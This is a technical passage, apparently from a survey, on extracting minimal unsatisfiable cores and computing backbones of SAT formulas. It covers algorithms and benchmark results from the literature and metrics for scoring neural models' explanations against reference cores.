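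This fits the results of *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction* (Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva, 2012), which compared eleven extractors on 500 formulas from applications such as hardware verification and bioinformatics. Each formula was trimmed first, with a limit of 1,200 seconds for the rest of the work. The solver Sat4j, which offers all three methods, found a minimal core for 453 formulas with deletion, 429 with QuickXplain and 158 with insertion.

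### Making fewer solver calls

The best extractor in that comparison solved 488 formulas. It is essentially deletion with several ways of getting more out of each solver call.

When the answer is UNSAT, the solver can return a core of the clauses it was given, and the program can delete every clause outside that core. If the program goes through F from c1 to c7, the second call tests the formula without c2. No refutation can then use c3 or c7, so the solver has to return M2, and the program deletes c3 and c7 without testing them. This reduces the run to five calls. Deleting clauses this way also makes the outcome harder to predict. If the program goes from c7 to c1, the first call tests the formula without c7, and the solver may return either M1 or M2. If it returns M2, the run ends with M2, although plain deletion in this order gives M1.

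When the answer is SAT, the solver returns an assignment that satisfies every remaining clause except the one under test. Model rotation uses this assignment to find other necessary clauses. The program flips one variable in the violated clause to satisfy it. If exactly one other clause is now violated, that clause is necessary too, because the new assignment satisfies all the others.

For example, once M2 is all that remains of F, the program tests c4. The solver returns the assignment with a true and c and d false, which violates only c4. Flipping c satisfies c4 and violates only c5, so c5 is necessary. Flipping d then violates only c6, so c6 is also necessary. With the core returned in the previous step, these flips reduce the run to three solver calls, for c1, c2 and c4.

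Rotation finds no more necessary clauses after the first call, which tests c1, because c1 is the only necessary clause of F. In the satisfying assignment for G, a is false, and flipping it violates both c2 and c4. More generally, rotation cannot find any necessary clauses while a formula has two minimal cores with no clause in common, because no clause is necessary then. Deletion must first remove a clause from one of those cores.

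In recursive rotation, the program tries every variable of each violated clause, rather than following a single chain of flips. Belov and Marques-Silva tested this in their extractor MUSer2 on the same 500 formulas:

| Version of MUSer2 | Formulas solved | Solver calls | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rotation | 457 | 1,741,954 | 44,227 s |
| Simple rotation | 474 | 797,490 | 20,249 s |
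| Recursive rotation | 488 | 570,303 | 12,609 s |

The calls and times cover only the formulas that every version solved. On average, recursive rotation found 78% of the clauses in the minimal cores, and the cores were no larger than before. On design-debugging formulas, it found 95%, and MUSer2 solved all 120 formulas instead of 103.

In the remaining solver calls, the program can add the negation of the clause it has removed, which gives the solver extra unit clauses to propagate. Since the whole set is UNSAT, any assignment that satisfies the other clauses must violate the removed one, so the addition doesn't change the answer. But if the solver uses these unit clauses in its proof, the program can't use the returned core to delete other clauses.

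### Smallest cores and complete lists

None of these methods guarantees a smallest core. Belov and colleagues describe hardware applications where a smallest core would be ideal. In one, the core shows which memory elements engineers can ignore, and each one they ignore halves the number of states they have to check. But Belov and colleagues consider that smallest cores take too much computation to find, so they use minimal ones.

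The usual way to find a smallest core uses the duality between cores and correction sets. The program repeatedly computes a smallest set of clauses that hits every correction set found so far. If this hitting set is SAT, the program adds clauses to it for as long as it stays SAT. The clauses left out form a new correction set, which the hitting set missed. If the hitting set is UNSAT, it is a smallest core, because every core must hit every correction set and so can't have fewer clauses.

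On F, a run might go like this:

| Smallest hitting set | Answer | New correction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {} | SAT | {c1} |
| {c1} | SAT | {c2, c4} |
| {c1, c2} | SAT | {c3, c4} |
| {c1, c4} | SAT | {c2, c5} |
| {c1, c2, c3} | UNSAT | none, so M1 is a smallest core |

This run needed four of the seven correction sets. It might have needed more with other choices, since {c1, c2, c4} also hits the first four and is SAT. On large formulas, the number of correction sets can grow exponentially, and the program has to find a smallest hitting set in every round, which is an NP-hard problem.

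To list all minimal cores, a program has to keep track of which subsets of the clauses it has already dealt with. MARCO, which Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, describe in detail, does this with a second SAT formula, the map. The map has one variable xᵢ for each clause cᵢ, and a satisfying assignment for it picks out a subset that the program hasn't covered yet. MARCO then proceeds as follows:

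1. It asks a solver for a satisfying assignment of the map and takes the corresponding subset of clauses.
2. If the subset is UNSAT, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal core with any of the methods above. It outputs the core and adds a clause to the map that rules out every set containing it. For M1, this clause is (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3).
3. If the subset is SAT, MARCO adds clauses to it until no more will fit. It then rules out every subset of the result. For G, which lacks only c1, the map gets the clause (x1).
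4. It stops when the map itself is UNSAT.

Liffiton and Malik (2013), in *Enumerating Infeasibility*, used MUSer2 for the shrinking step. The Python library CPMpy also includes a version of MARCO.

Each round yields either a new minimal core or a new correction set, and MARCO can't stop until it has found all of both. F takes nine rounds, two for the minimal cores and seven for the correction sets. The Mercedes formula would take almost seven million rounds, or about 19 hours at a hundredth of a second each. Even a formula with few minimal cores can take very long. With 30 separate contradictions of the form (xᵢ) and (¬xᵢ), MARCO might output all 30 minimal cores early and still need more than a billion rounds, one per correction set, to establish that there are no others.

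Another approach is to compute all the correction sets first and derive the minimal cores from them. This can be faster when it is feasible to list every correction set, but otherwise the program may run out of time before it outputs a single core. MARCO produces cores throughout its run, so it is better for anyone who wants several cores but doesn't need all of them. Previti, Mencía and colleagues likewise note in *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching* that listing all correction sets is often impossible and that applications make do with some of them.

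### WhyUnsat

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues built WhyUnsat for industrial planning, timetabling and scheduling, where a user writes perhaps a few hundred constraints and each becomes many clauses. If the solver returns UNSAT, the user wants to know which constraints conflict, preferably in less time than the solver took. WhyUnsat therefore looks for a minimal group core, where each group consists of the clauses of one constraint.

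WhyUnsat starts with a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the user saved one from the original run, WhyUnsat uses it instead of solving the formula again. Otherwise, it runs a solver (currently Kissat) to produce one. It then trims the proof to get a core of clauses and, by default, repeats this until a round shrinks the core by less than 20%.

Next, WhyUnsat looks up which constraints these clauses came from. Different constraints can produce the same clause, so it picks a small set of constraints that covers the whole core and immediately shows this set to the user.

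The set may contain unnecessary constraints even if the clause core was minimal. Suppose F came from four constraints with the clauses {c1, c4}, {c2, c5, c6}, {c3} and {c7}. The minimal core M1 uses clauses from the first three constraints. But the first two together already contain M2, so the third is unnecessary.

In the last stage, WhyUnsat removes such constraints by deletion, with many processors testing different constraints at once. If the formula is SAT without a constraint, that constraint is necessary and stays necessary as others are deleted. If the formula is still UNSAT, WhyUnsat deletes the constraint, interrupts the other tests and restarts them without it. It has to restart them because two constraints may each be removable alone but not together. For example, F stays UNSAT if only c2 or only c4 is removed, but becomes SAT if both are.

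One of their examples has 200 tasks and six machines, which gives about 22,000 variables and 1.5 million clauses. Kissat takes about 6 seconds to find it UNSAT. WhyUnsat displayed an explanation after 6.2 seconds and proved it minimal 2.3 seconds later. The explanation consists of eight constraints. One states the general rules of the problem, and the others concern four tasks and two machines:

- Tasks 112 and 137 must run between hours 20 and 50, and 112 must end before 137 starts.
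- Tasks 191 and 199 must run between hours 30 and 50.
- All four can run only on machines 3 and 6, which take one task at a time.
- Task 112 takes at least 10 hours, and each of the others takes at least 11.

A reader can finish the argument by hand. Task 112 ends at hour 30 at the earliest, so task 137 also has to fit between hours 30 and 50. Three tasks must then run on two machines in those 20 hours, so two of them must share a machine, and together they need at least 22 hours. The eight constraints contribute about 592,000 clauses, so this short explanation depends on a record of which clauses belong to which constraint.

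Nieuwenhuis and colleagues compared WhyUnsat with two other extractors, MUSer2 and HaifaHLMUC, on three kinds of formulas, 20 of each, with a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives the average time in seconds until the tool found its first explanation and until it proved an explanation minimal. Runs without a result count as 600 seconds.

| Problem | WhyUnsat | MUSer2 | HaifaHLMUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
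| Project scheduling | 22.6 / 40.4 | 125.5 / 187.3 | No useful result |
| Timetabling | 7.5 / 9.2 | 209.1 / 307 | 91.6 / 134.5 |
| Event planning | 3.5 / 46.7 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 1.1 / 600 |

These are the developers' own benchmarks. WhyUnsat ran on 16 processor cores and used a different solver from the other two tools, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method. The developers also say that WhyUnsat is unsuitable for circuit analysis, where the other tools do well. In those problems, each constraint has about three clauses and a minimal core can contain thousands of constraints.

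The core sizes matter more for reference explanations. On one scheduling formula, WhyUnsat found a minimal core of 4 constraints and MUSer2 found one of 32. On the 20 event-planning formulas, WhyUnsat's minimal cores had 3 constraints in 18 cases and never more than 7, while MUSer2's had between 11 and 24. The developers checked this surprising result in several ways and found that these formulas have at least two independent reasons for being UNSAT, a large one that is easy for a solver to prove and a small one that is hard. They suspect that WhyUnsat finds the small one because of how it chooses constraints to cover the clause core. Using MUSer2's output as the reference would have missed the short explanation for all 20 formulas.

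### Which formulas allow a minimal core at all?

Minimising a core takes many solver calls, so the running time depends mostly on how many clauses survive trimming and how long each call takes. The number of clauses in the original formula is a poor guide to it. In the MUSer2 experiments with recursive rotation, a call took about 22 milliseconds on average, which makes thousands of calls practical. If each call took a minute, plain deletion on a trimmed core of 1,000 clauses would take almost 17 hours. Calls can also get slower as the core shrinks, as they did on the event-planning formulas when WhyUnsat approached the small core.

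Extraction times can also rise steeply within a family of similar formulas. Belov and Marques-Silva ran MUSer2 without prior trimming on longmult4 to longmult7, and it took 0.4, 2.5, 13 and 103 seconds. It took 35 minutes on 4pipe, a formula from another family, and ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on the related 4pipe_k.

As a rough guide, finding a minimal core is feasible for many formulas with tens of thousands of clauses. It is sometimes feasible for a formula with more than a million, if the solver refutes it in seconds and the clauses fall into a few hundred groups. Most formulas that researchers give to neural networks and language models are much smaller, so finding a minimal core should take a fraction of a second, and there is little reason to settle for a trimmed one. For formulas as small as F, a program can also list every minimal core.

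## What is a backbone, and how is it computed?

A satisfiable formula has no core, so the usual reference for a "SAT" answer is the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment. The formula G, which is F without c1, has three such assignments:

| a | b | c | d | e | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | false | true |
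| false | false | false | false | true | true |

The first four columns never change, so the backbone of G is ¬a, ¬b, ¬c and ¬d. The variables e and f can each take either value, but they can't both be false.

In *On Computing Backbones*, Janota gives the example of a car buyer who has chosen an electric engine. Electric cars must have an automatic gearbox, and no car has both an automatic and a manual one. The backbone then contains "automatic" and "not manual", so a configuration program can fill in both. Janota also notes that a formula with n variables and k backbone literals has at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ satisfying assignments. For G this limit is 2² = 4, and c7 rules out one of those four assignments.

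*A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues, 2026) describes similar uses in software with thousands of optional features. If the backbone contains the negation of a feature, nobody can select that feature. The Linux kernel has 4,766 such "dead" features. The backbone also simplifies a formula, because a program can delete every clause that a backbone literal satisfies and remove the opposite literals from the other clauses. For G, this leaves the four backbone literals and (e ∨ f). Cambelo and colleagues tried to convert a formula with 240,767 clauses into a form that makes its satisfying assignments easy to count. The conversion program stopped without a result after almost two and a half hours, but it finished in 63 seconds after they simplified the formula with its backbone.

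A satisfiable formula has only one backbone, whereas an unsatisfiable formula can have millions of minimal cores. The backbone depends only on the satisfying assignments, so rewriting the clauses doesn't change it as long as those assignments stay the same. For example, adding c8 = (a ∨ ¬b) to G doesn't change the backbone, because b is false in every satisfying assignment of G, which makes c8 true.

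### Why UNSAT formulas need another definition

If a backbone is defined as the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment, then the backbone of an UNSAT formula contains every literal, including both a and ¬a, because there are no satisfying assignments. *CadiBack* (Biere, Froleyks and Wang, 2023) avoids this by also requiring each literal to be true in at least one satisfying assignment, which makes the backbone of an UNSAT formula always empty. Under either definition, the backbone can't be used to explain why a particular formula is UNSAT.

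*Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability* (Kilby, Slaney and colleagues, 2005) mentions an alternative definition from Monasson and colleagues, in which the backbone is the set of literals that are true in every assignment that violates the fewest clauses. For F, these assignments violate only c1, because {c1} is the only correction set with a single clause. They are the three assignments that satisfy G, so F has the same backbone as G. That backbone includes ¬a, even though c1 requires a to be true. This definition therefore describes the smallest repair of F and doesn't show what the conflict was.

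This definition also gives an empty backbone for any formula that is itself a minimal core. Each variable v in a minimal core occurs both plain and negated, since otherwise one value of v would satisfy all of its clauses and they would be unnecessary. Because the core is minimal, some assignment violates just one clause, which contains v, and so makes v false. Another violates just one clause, which contains ¬v, and makes v true, so neither v nor ¬v is in the backbone. The clauses c1, c2 and c3 alone therefore have an empty backbone, although their conflict is as simple as possible.

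### Every backbone literal has its own cores

A literal is in the backbone of a satisfiable formula if every satisfying assignment makes it true. This is the case exactly when adding the literal's negation as a unit clause makes the formula UNSAT.

The extended formula therefore has minimal cores, and each of them contains the added clause, because the original clauses are satisfiable together. The other clauses in the core are a reason for the backbone literal. Adding (a) to G gives F, whose minimal cores are {c1, c2, c3} and {c1, c4, c5, c6}. So ¬a has two separate reasons:

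| Backbone literal of G | Clause to add | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ¬a | (a) | {c2, c3} and {c4, c5, c6} |
| ¬b | (b) | {c3} |
| ¬c | (c) | {c5, c6} |
| ¬d | (d) | {c6} |

A formula has only one backbone, but there can be many reasons why a literal belongs to it. For example, the earlier chain formula with two routes per step becomes satisfiable if we remove the unit clause that makes the last variable false. The last variable is then true in every satisfying assignment, and with 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 minimal sets of clauses that force it to be true. Even if a model lists the right backbone, a reader can't tell from the list which of these reasons the model used, if any.

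### How hard is it to find a backbone?

Deciding whether a literal is in the backbone is coNP-complete, a result that Biere and colleagues credit to Janota. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, the certificate is a satisfying assignment in which the literal is false. A "yes" answer requires a proof that no such assignment exists.

Deciding whether a variable is in the backbone is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is UNSAT. If we add a new variable z to every clause of a formula, the result is satisfiable, since setting z to true satisfies every clause. But z is in the backbone exactly when the original formula is UNSAT. For a pigeonhole formula, any resolution proof that z is in the backbone is exponentially long.

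Computing even part of the backbone is hard in general. Kilby and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time procedure can always return a fixed fraction of the backbone without errors, unless P = NP. Suppose such a procedure existed. However small the fraction, it would return at least one literal whenever the backbone isn't empty. We could make that literal true, simplify the formula, and run the procedure again. If it returned nothing, the backbone would be empty, so we could make any literal true and continue. This would find a satisfying assignment if there was one, so it would solve SAT in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

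Their other theorem covers procedures that, whenever the backbone isn't empty, return a fixed fraction of it and are wrong about fewer than half of the literals they return. Suppose a procedure always finds at least half of the backbone. To test a formula, we make two copies of it, add a new variable x₁ to every clause of one copy and x₂ to every clause of the other, and then add a unit clause (z).

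- If the original formula is SAT, the backbone is just z. The procedure must return z, and it can't return anything else, because one wrong literal out of two is already half.
- If the original formula is UNSAT, the backbone is x₁, x₂ and z. The procedure must return at least two of these, so it returns x₁ or x₂.

We could therefore test satisfiability by checking whether the output contains x₁ or x₂. For smaller fractions, the same construction works with more copies.

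Both theorems are about guarantees for all formulas. The usual graph neural networks run in polynomial time, so they can't have such a guarantee either, unless P = NP. They could still predict most backbone literals correctly on the kinds of formulas they were trained on.

### Testing one literal at a time

The most direct way to compute a backbone is to list all satisfying assignments and compare them. On G, this takes four solver calls, one for each of the three satisfying assignments and one to confirm there are no others. But some formulas have too many satisfying assignments to list. Cambelo and colleagues mention one from the car industry with about 5 × 10¹⁴⁴¹.

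The basic practical method tests literals instead:

1. Find one satisfying assignment. Its literals are the only candidates, since a backbone literal is true in every satisfying assignment.
2. Pick a candidate and ask the solver for a satisfying assignment that makes it false.
3. If there is none, the candidate is in the backbone. Otherwise, drop every candidate that the new assignment makes false.
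4. Continue until no untested candidates remain.

On G, this can take six solver calls:

| Call | Formula | Answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | G | SAT, with only e true | Candidates are ¬a, ¬b, ¬c, ¬d, e and ¬f |
| 2 | G and (a) | UNSAT | ¬a is in the backbone |
| 3 | G and (b) | UNSAT | ¬b is in the backbone |
| 4 | G and (c) | UNSAT | ¬c is in the backbone |
| 5 | G and (d) | UNSAT | ¬d is in the backbone |
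| 6 | G and (¬e) | SAT, with only f true | Drop e and ¬f |

The last call settles two candidates. If the first assignment had made both e and f true, the method would have needed a seventh call. It needs at most n + 1 calls for a formula with n variables.

A real solver would do better on G, because unit propagation fixes a, b, c and d during the first call. But unit propagation doesn't always find the whole backbone. For example, (x ∨ y) and (x ∨ ¬y) together force x to be true, although neither is a unit clause.

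### Testing several literals at once

The basic method needs a separate call for every backbone literal, which is slow when the backbone is large. MiniBones, a tool that Janota, Lynce and Marques-Silva presented in 2015, can test a group of candidates, called a chunk, in one call. There are two ways to do this.

One way to test a chunk is to add a clause requiring at least one of its literals to be false. If the result is UNSAT, the whole chunk is in the backbone. For the chunk ¬a, ¬b, ¬c and ¬d, the added clause is (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d), and one call replaces calls 2 to 5 above. If the result is SAT, the new assignment eliminates at least one candidate. This works well when most candidates are in the backbone.

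The other way is to assume that every literal in the chunk is false. If the result is SAT, none of them is in the backbone. For example, suppose the remaining candidates for G are e and ¬f. The solver can make e false and f true together, which eliminates both. If the result is UNSAT, the solver returns a core of the assumptions. If the core has only one assumption, the corresponding candidate is in the backbone.

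A core with several assumptions doesn't show whether any particular candidate is in the backbone. Suppose the first assignment made e and f both true, so both are candidates. Assuming both are false violates c7, and the core contains both assumptions, but neither e nor f is in the backbone. The program sets such literals aside, retries the rest of the chunk, and then tests any remaining literals one at a time.

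### Flippable literals

A program can also eliminate some candidates without calling the solver. If changing one variable's value in a satisfying assignment gives another satisfying assignment, that variable's literal is called flippable, and neither the variable nor its negation is in the backbone.

To find out whether a literal is flippable, the program checks whether each clause that contains it also contains another true literal. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, use the related notion of support, which is the number of clauses that a variable alone satisfies under a given assignment. A literal of a satisfying assignment is flippable exactly when its variable has a support of zero. In the assignment for G with only e true, the supports are:

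| Variable | Clauses it alone satisfies | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | c2, c4 | 2 |
| b | c3 | 1 |
| c | c5 | 1 |
| d | c6 | 1 |
| e | c7 | 1 |
| f | none | 0 |

So f is flippable, and the program can drop ¬f immediately. A backbone variable must have a support of at least 1 in every satisfying assignment, but the reverse isn't true, since e has a support of 1 here and isn't in the backbone. If the program then changes f to true, c7 no longer depends on e, and e becomes flippable as well. The program can then drop both candidates after the first solver call, and the basic method needs five calls instead of six.

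### CadiBack and the disagreement over algorithms

CadiBack, the tool that Biere and colleagues built on the solver CaDiCaL, combines several of these ideas. It starts with a chunk of one literal. After an UNSAT answer, it tests all remaining candidates as one chunk, and after a SAT answer, it goes back to one literal. If a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, CadiBack therefore needs only three calls, one to find the assignment, one to test a single literal, and one to confirm all the others together.

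They tested it on 1,798 satisfiable formulas from solver competitions, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The table shows how many backbones each version completed:

| Version | Backbones completed |
| --- | --- |
| CadiBack, default | 732 |
| Without checking for flippable literals | 729 |
| Actually flipping the flippable literals | 725 |
| Chunks that grow tenfold after each UNSAT answer | 702 |
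| One literal at a time | 692 |
| Using returned cores first | 672 |
| Dropping only one candidate after each SAT answer | 612 |
| MiniBones, best version | 458 |

CadiBack completed 60% more backbones than MiniBones, partly because it uses a newer solver. CadiBack found a first satisfying assignment for 1,573 formulas and MiniBones for 1,152. Of the formulas for which each tool found an assignment, CadiBack completed the backbones of 47% and MiniBones 40%.

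Flipping literals saved many solver calls but hardly any time. CadiBack made about 2.07 million calls without checking for flippable literals, 1.48 million with the check, and 0.99 million when it also flipped them, but the number of completed backbones barely changed. The calls it avoided were presumably the easy ones, because a flippable literal always leads to a SAT answer.

Different algorithms did best in other studies. Cambelo and colleagues report that, in the MiniBones experiments, returned cores worked best when less than a quarter of the literals were in the backbone, and that checking for flippable literals slowed the tool down. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by testing one literal at a time with extra rules for eliminating candidates. All three groups used competition formulas.

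Cambelo and colleagues compared methods on 2,371 formulas that describe configurable systems. Testing one literal at a time was fastest for formulas with up to 1,000 variables. For larger ones, the best practical choice was a version of CadiBack that uses returned cores and adjusts the chunk size as it runs. CadiBack's default version was the fastest on only 0.59% of the formulas. The extra rules from Zhang and colleagues made the basic method slower.

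These formulas are much simpler than you would expect from their size. In a typical one, about 98% of the clauses have at most two literals, and a formula with only such clauses can be solved in polynomial time. The recommended version computed the backbone of a Linux kernel formula with 186,059 variables in 23 seconds. It took 187 seconds on a Coreboot firmware formula with fewer than half as many variables.

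The choice of algorithm matters much less for backbones than for cores as reference explanations, because every correct program returns the same backbone for a given formula. Biere and colleagues used this fact to check their tool, CadiBack, by comparing the backbone sizes from 12 versions of it and two versions of MiniBones.

Running time can still be a problem on large formulas. CadiBack computed the complete backbone for only 41% of 1,798 competition formulas, although another solver had found a satisfying assignment for each of them within 5,000 seconds on a faster machine. An unfinished run still gives correct labels for the literals it has confirmed or eliminated, and only the remaining candidates are unknown.

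### Backbone size in random formulas

Many experiments with learned SAT models use random 3-SAT formulas, in which every clause has three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Large formulas of this kind are almost always SAT below a threshold ratio of clauses to variables, and almost always UNSAT above it. Shoham and colleagues put this threshold at around 4.26.

Adding clauses can only remove satisfying assignments, so the backbone never shrinks while the formula stays SAT. In large formulas, most of the growth has to happen close to the threshold. Suppose half of the variables are in the backbone. A new random clause contradicts the backbone if all three of its variables are in it and all three literals have the wrong sign. This happens with probability (1/2 × 1/2)³, or 1 in 64. So on average, at most 64 more clauses would make the formula UNSAT, however many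 variables it has.

Adding 64 clauses to a formula with a million variables raises the ratio of clauses to variables by 0.000064. A large formula clearly below the threshold almost always stays satisfiable after far more than 64 additions, so only a tiny share of its variables can be in the backbone.

Kilby and colleagues measured the backbones of small satisfiable formulas near the threshold, with 1,000 formulas of each size:

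| Variables | Clauses per variable | Average backbone size | Share of variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.55 | 13.7 | 69% |
| 50 | 4.36 | 30.8 | 62% |
| 100 | 4.30 | 53.6 | 54% |

The smaller formulas also have slightly more clauses per variable, which may explain part of the difference. Other kinds of formulas have different proportions. *NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 27% across a mixed collection used to train a network.

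Formulas with larger backbones can be harder or easier to solve, depending on the number of variables. Kilby and colleagues measured the correlation between backbone size and the logarithm of the number of search steps a solver needed. It was 0.48 for formulas with 225 variables and −0.88 for those with 20, so among the smaller formulas, those with larger backbones tended to be easier. A large backbone might make a formula harder because a solver that guesses the wrong value for a backbone variable has to undo it later. If a model does better or worse on formulas with large backbones, this may therefore reflect how difficult those formulas are in general.

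### Backbones within a cluster of solutions

A formula can have an empty backbone even when its variables are tightly constrained. One example is the formula with clauses (¬x ∨ y), (¬y ∨ z), (¬z ∨ x) and (e ∨ f). The first three clauses force x, y and z to be equal, so the formula has six satisfying assignments, three with x, y and z all true and three with them all false. None of the five variables has the same value in all six, so the backbone is empty.

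But the satisfying assignments fall into two clusters. Within each cluster, we can get from any assignment to any other by changing e or f, one at a time, without violating a clause. To get to the other cluster, we have to change x, y and z together. The literals that are true throughout a cluster are its local backbone, which is x, y and z in one cluster and ¬x, ¬y and ¬z in the other. In G, all three satisfying assignments belong to the same cluster, so the local backbone is the same as the ordinary one.

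Calculations from statistical physics predict that the satisfying assignments of large random 3-SAT formulas split into many distant clusters somewhat below the threshold. The ordinary backbone can then be almost empty even if a cluster fixes many variables. A program that improves an assignment by changing one variable at a time could get stuck with one cluster's fixed values and never find the other clusters.

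The usual solver test can't identify a local backbone. If we ask for a satisfying assignment with x false, the solver returns one from the other cluster. This shows that x isn't in the ordinary backbone, but not whether x can change within its own cluster. Flipping literals one at a time has the opposite limitation. Starting from an assignment with all five variables true, it eliminates e and f but can't eliminate x, y or z.

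## How is a model's explanation compared with the reference, and what does agreement show?

Suppose a model answers "UNSAT" on F and gives M2 = {c1, c4, c5, c6} as the reason, but the stored reference is M1 = {c1, c2, c3}. M2 is a complete reason with no unnecessary clauses, yet it counts as mostly wrong under the usual scores. The meaning of a score therefore depends on what it compares and how.

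### What researchers can compare

A reference core is a set of clauses. Models and the tools for studying them produce several kinds of output that researchers can compare with it:

- A network trained to predict cores gives each clause or variable a score.
- An explanation method such as GNNExplainer gives each edge of the formula's graph an importance score, called an attribution. A researcher then has to turn edge scores into clause scores. Adding up the scores of a clause's edges favours long clauses, and averaging them doesn't.
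- A probe is a small classifier that takes a clause's vector from inside the network and predicts whether the clause is in the core.
- A language model's written argument mentions some clauses and leaves out others.

If a network was trained to predict cores, a good score shows that cores are learnable, but not that a network trained only to answer SAT or UNSAT relies on them. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain enough information to work out the core, though the network may never use that information.

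When the explanation is an attribution, a bad score may be due to the explanation method. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, tested eight methods on graphs with planted shapes. They measured how unfaithful the explanations were to the network, and this unfaithfulness was 60% lower when the shape was a triangle than when it was a five-node house. Cores can have hundreds of clauses, so attributions might miss them even if the network used them.

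### Measuring the overlap of two sets

Let TP be the number of clauses the model names that are in the reference, FP the number it names that aren't, and FN the number of reference clauses it misses. Comparing M2 with M1 as the reference gives TP = 1, FP = 3 and FN = 2.

| Measure | Formula | M2 against M1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1/4 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1/3 |
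| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2/7 |
| Jaccard overlap | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 1/6 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard overlap, so the two measures always rank answers to the same formula in the same order. The same measures work for core variables. If the explanation gives the variables of M2 (a, c and d) and the reference is those of M1 (a and b), the precision is 1/3 and the recall is 1/2.

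### Measuring a ranking

If the model gives scores, a researcher can choose a cutoff and count everything above it as part of the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes or edges. Under that rule, if a core makes up 60% of a formula, even a perfect ranking can't reach a Jaccard overlap above 25/60, or about 0.42. Precision at the size of the core avoids this problem by taking as many top-ranked clauses as the core contains, which also makes precision and recall equal.

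Suppose a model ranks the clauses of F in the order c1, c4, c2, c5, c3, c6, c7. M1 has three clauses, and two of them are in the model's top three, so precision at the size of the core is 2/3.

Two other measures use the whole ranking. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff moves down the list. A common estimate averages the precision at each position where a core clause appears, which here gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random core clause scores higher than a random clause outside the core, with ties counting as half. Three core clauses and four others make 12 pairs, and the core clause scores higher in 9 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

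### The share of clauses in the core

Most of these numbers depend heavily on how much of the formula is in the core. The table shows them for a model that flags 90% of the core clauses and 10% of the others.

| Share of clauses in the core | The model's precision | F1 for naming every clause | PR-AUC for random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 0.02 | about 0.01 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.18 | about 0.10 |
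| 50% | 90% | 0.67 | about 0.50 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.95 | about 0.90 |

Random scores have an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5 in every row, so ROC-AUC is easier to compare across formulas. But it can be misleadingly high when the core is small. If we add 93 irrelevant clauses to F and the model ranks them all at the bottom, its ROC-AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.99, but the top of its ranking, its PR-AUC and its precision at the size of the core stay the same.

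A high F1 is easy to get when the core is large. In Belov and Marques-Silva's experiments, a minimal core made up 93% of a trimmed formula on average. At that proportion, naming every clause gives an F1 of 0.96. A model with a reported F1 of 0.9 on trimmed formulas could therefore be doing worse than one that names every clause.

Pooling the clauses of all test formulas before computing ROC-AUC can also mislead, because a model gets credit for giving high scores to every clause of the formulas with large cores, even if it can't tell the clauses of any one formula apart. Computing ROC-AUC for each formula and then averaging prevents this.

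The same measures apply to backbones, and a formula has only one backbone to match. The trivial baseline, which names all the literals of some satisfying assignment, has a recall of 1. Its precision is the share of variables in the backbone, which is 4/6 for G. A benchmark has to specify how it treats formulas with an empty backbone, for which recall is 0/0, and whether the right variable with the wrong sign counts as a match.

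### When a valid core gets a bad score

An overlap score can rank a wrong explanation above a right one. The set {c1, c2} is satisfiable, so it doesn't explain why F is UNSAT, but its F1 score against M1 is 4/5. The full set of seven clauses scores 3/5 and M2 scores 2/7, although both are unsatisfiable.

Agreement with a single reference core is less informative when a formula has many minimal cores. In the 20-step chain formula with two routes per step, each minimal core has 42 of the 82 clauses. Suppose a model always names a randomly chosen minimal core, and the reference is a different one. On average they share the two unit clauses and half of the other 40, so the model's precision, recall and F1 average 22/42, or 0.52, even though every explanation is correct. Choosing 42 clauses at random gives almost the same score, 0.51, and naming all 82 gives a higher F1 of 0.68.

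One remedy is to compare the answer with every minimal core and keep the best score. Agarwal and colleagues do this for molecules, where either of two chemical groups attached to a carbon ring is a valid reason for classifying a molecule as mutagenic. Another is to use the union of all minimal cores as the reference. The third is to ask a solver whether the named clauses are UNSAT, and if so, whether they are minimal. For F, the Jaccard overlaps and solver checks are:

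| Named clauses | Against M1 | Best match | Against the union | UNSAT? | Minimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c1, c2, c3 (M1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| c1, c4, c5, c6 (M2) | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 | Yes | Yes |
| c1, c2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | – |
| c1, c2, c4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | – |
| c1 to c6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| c1 to c7 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 | Yes | No |

The best match treats M1 and M2 equally, but it requires a complete list of minimal cores and raises the scores of random guesses. On the chain formula, a random choice of 42 clauses scores about 0.69 instead of 0.51, because the best match includes whichever route overlaps more at each step. Random baselines must therefore be scored the same way as the model.

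Scoring against the union of the minimal cores gives M1 the same score as {c1, c2, c4}, even though that set is satisfiable. Listing every clause that could matter also scores higher than giving one argument. Precision against the union is still useful because it shows whether a model's explanation includes clauses that belong to no minimal core. Recall against the union is a poor measure of an explanation that was only supposed to give one reason.

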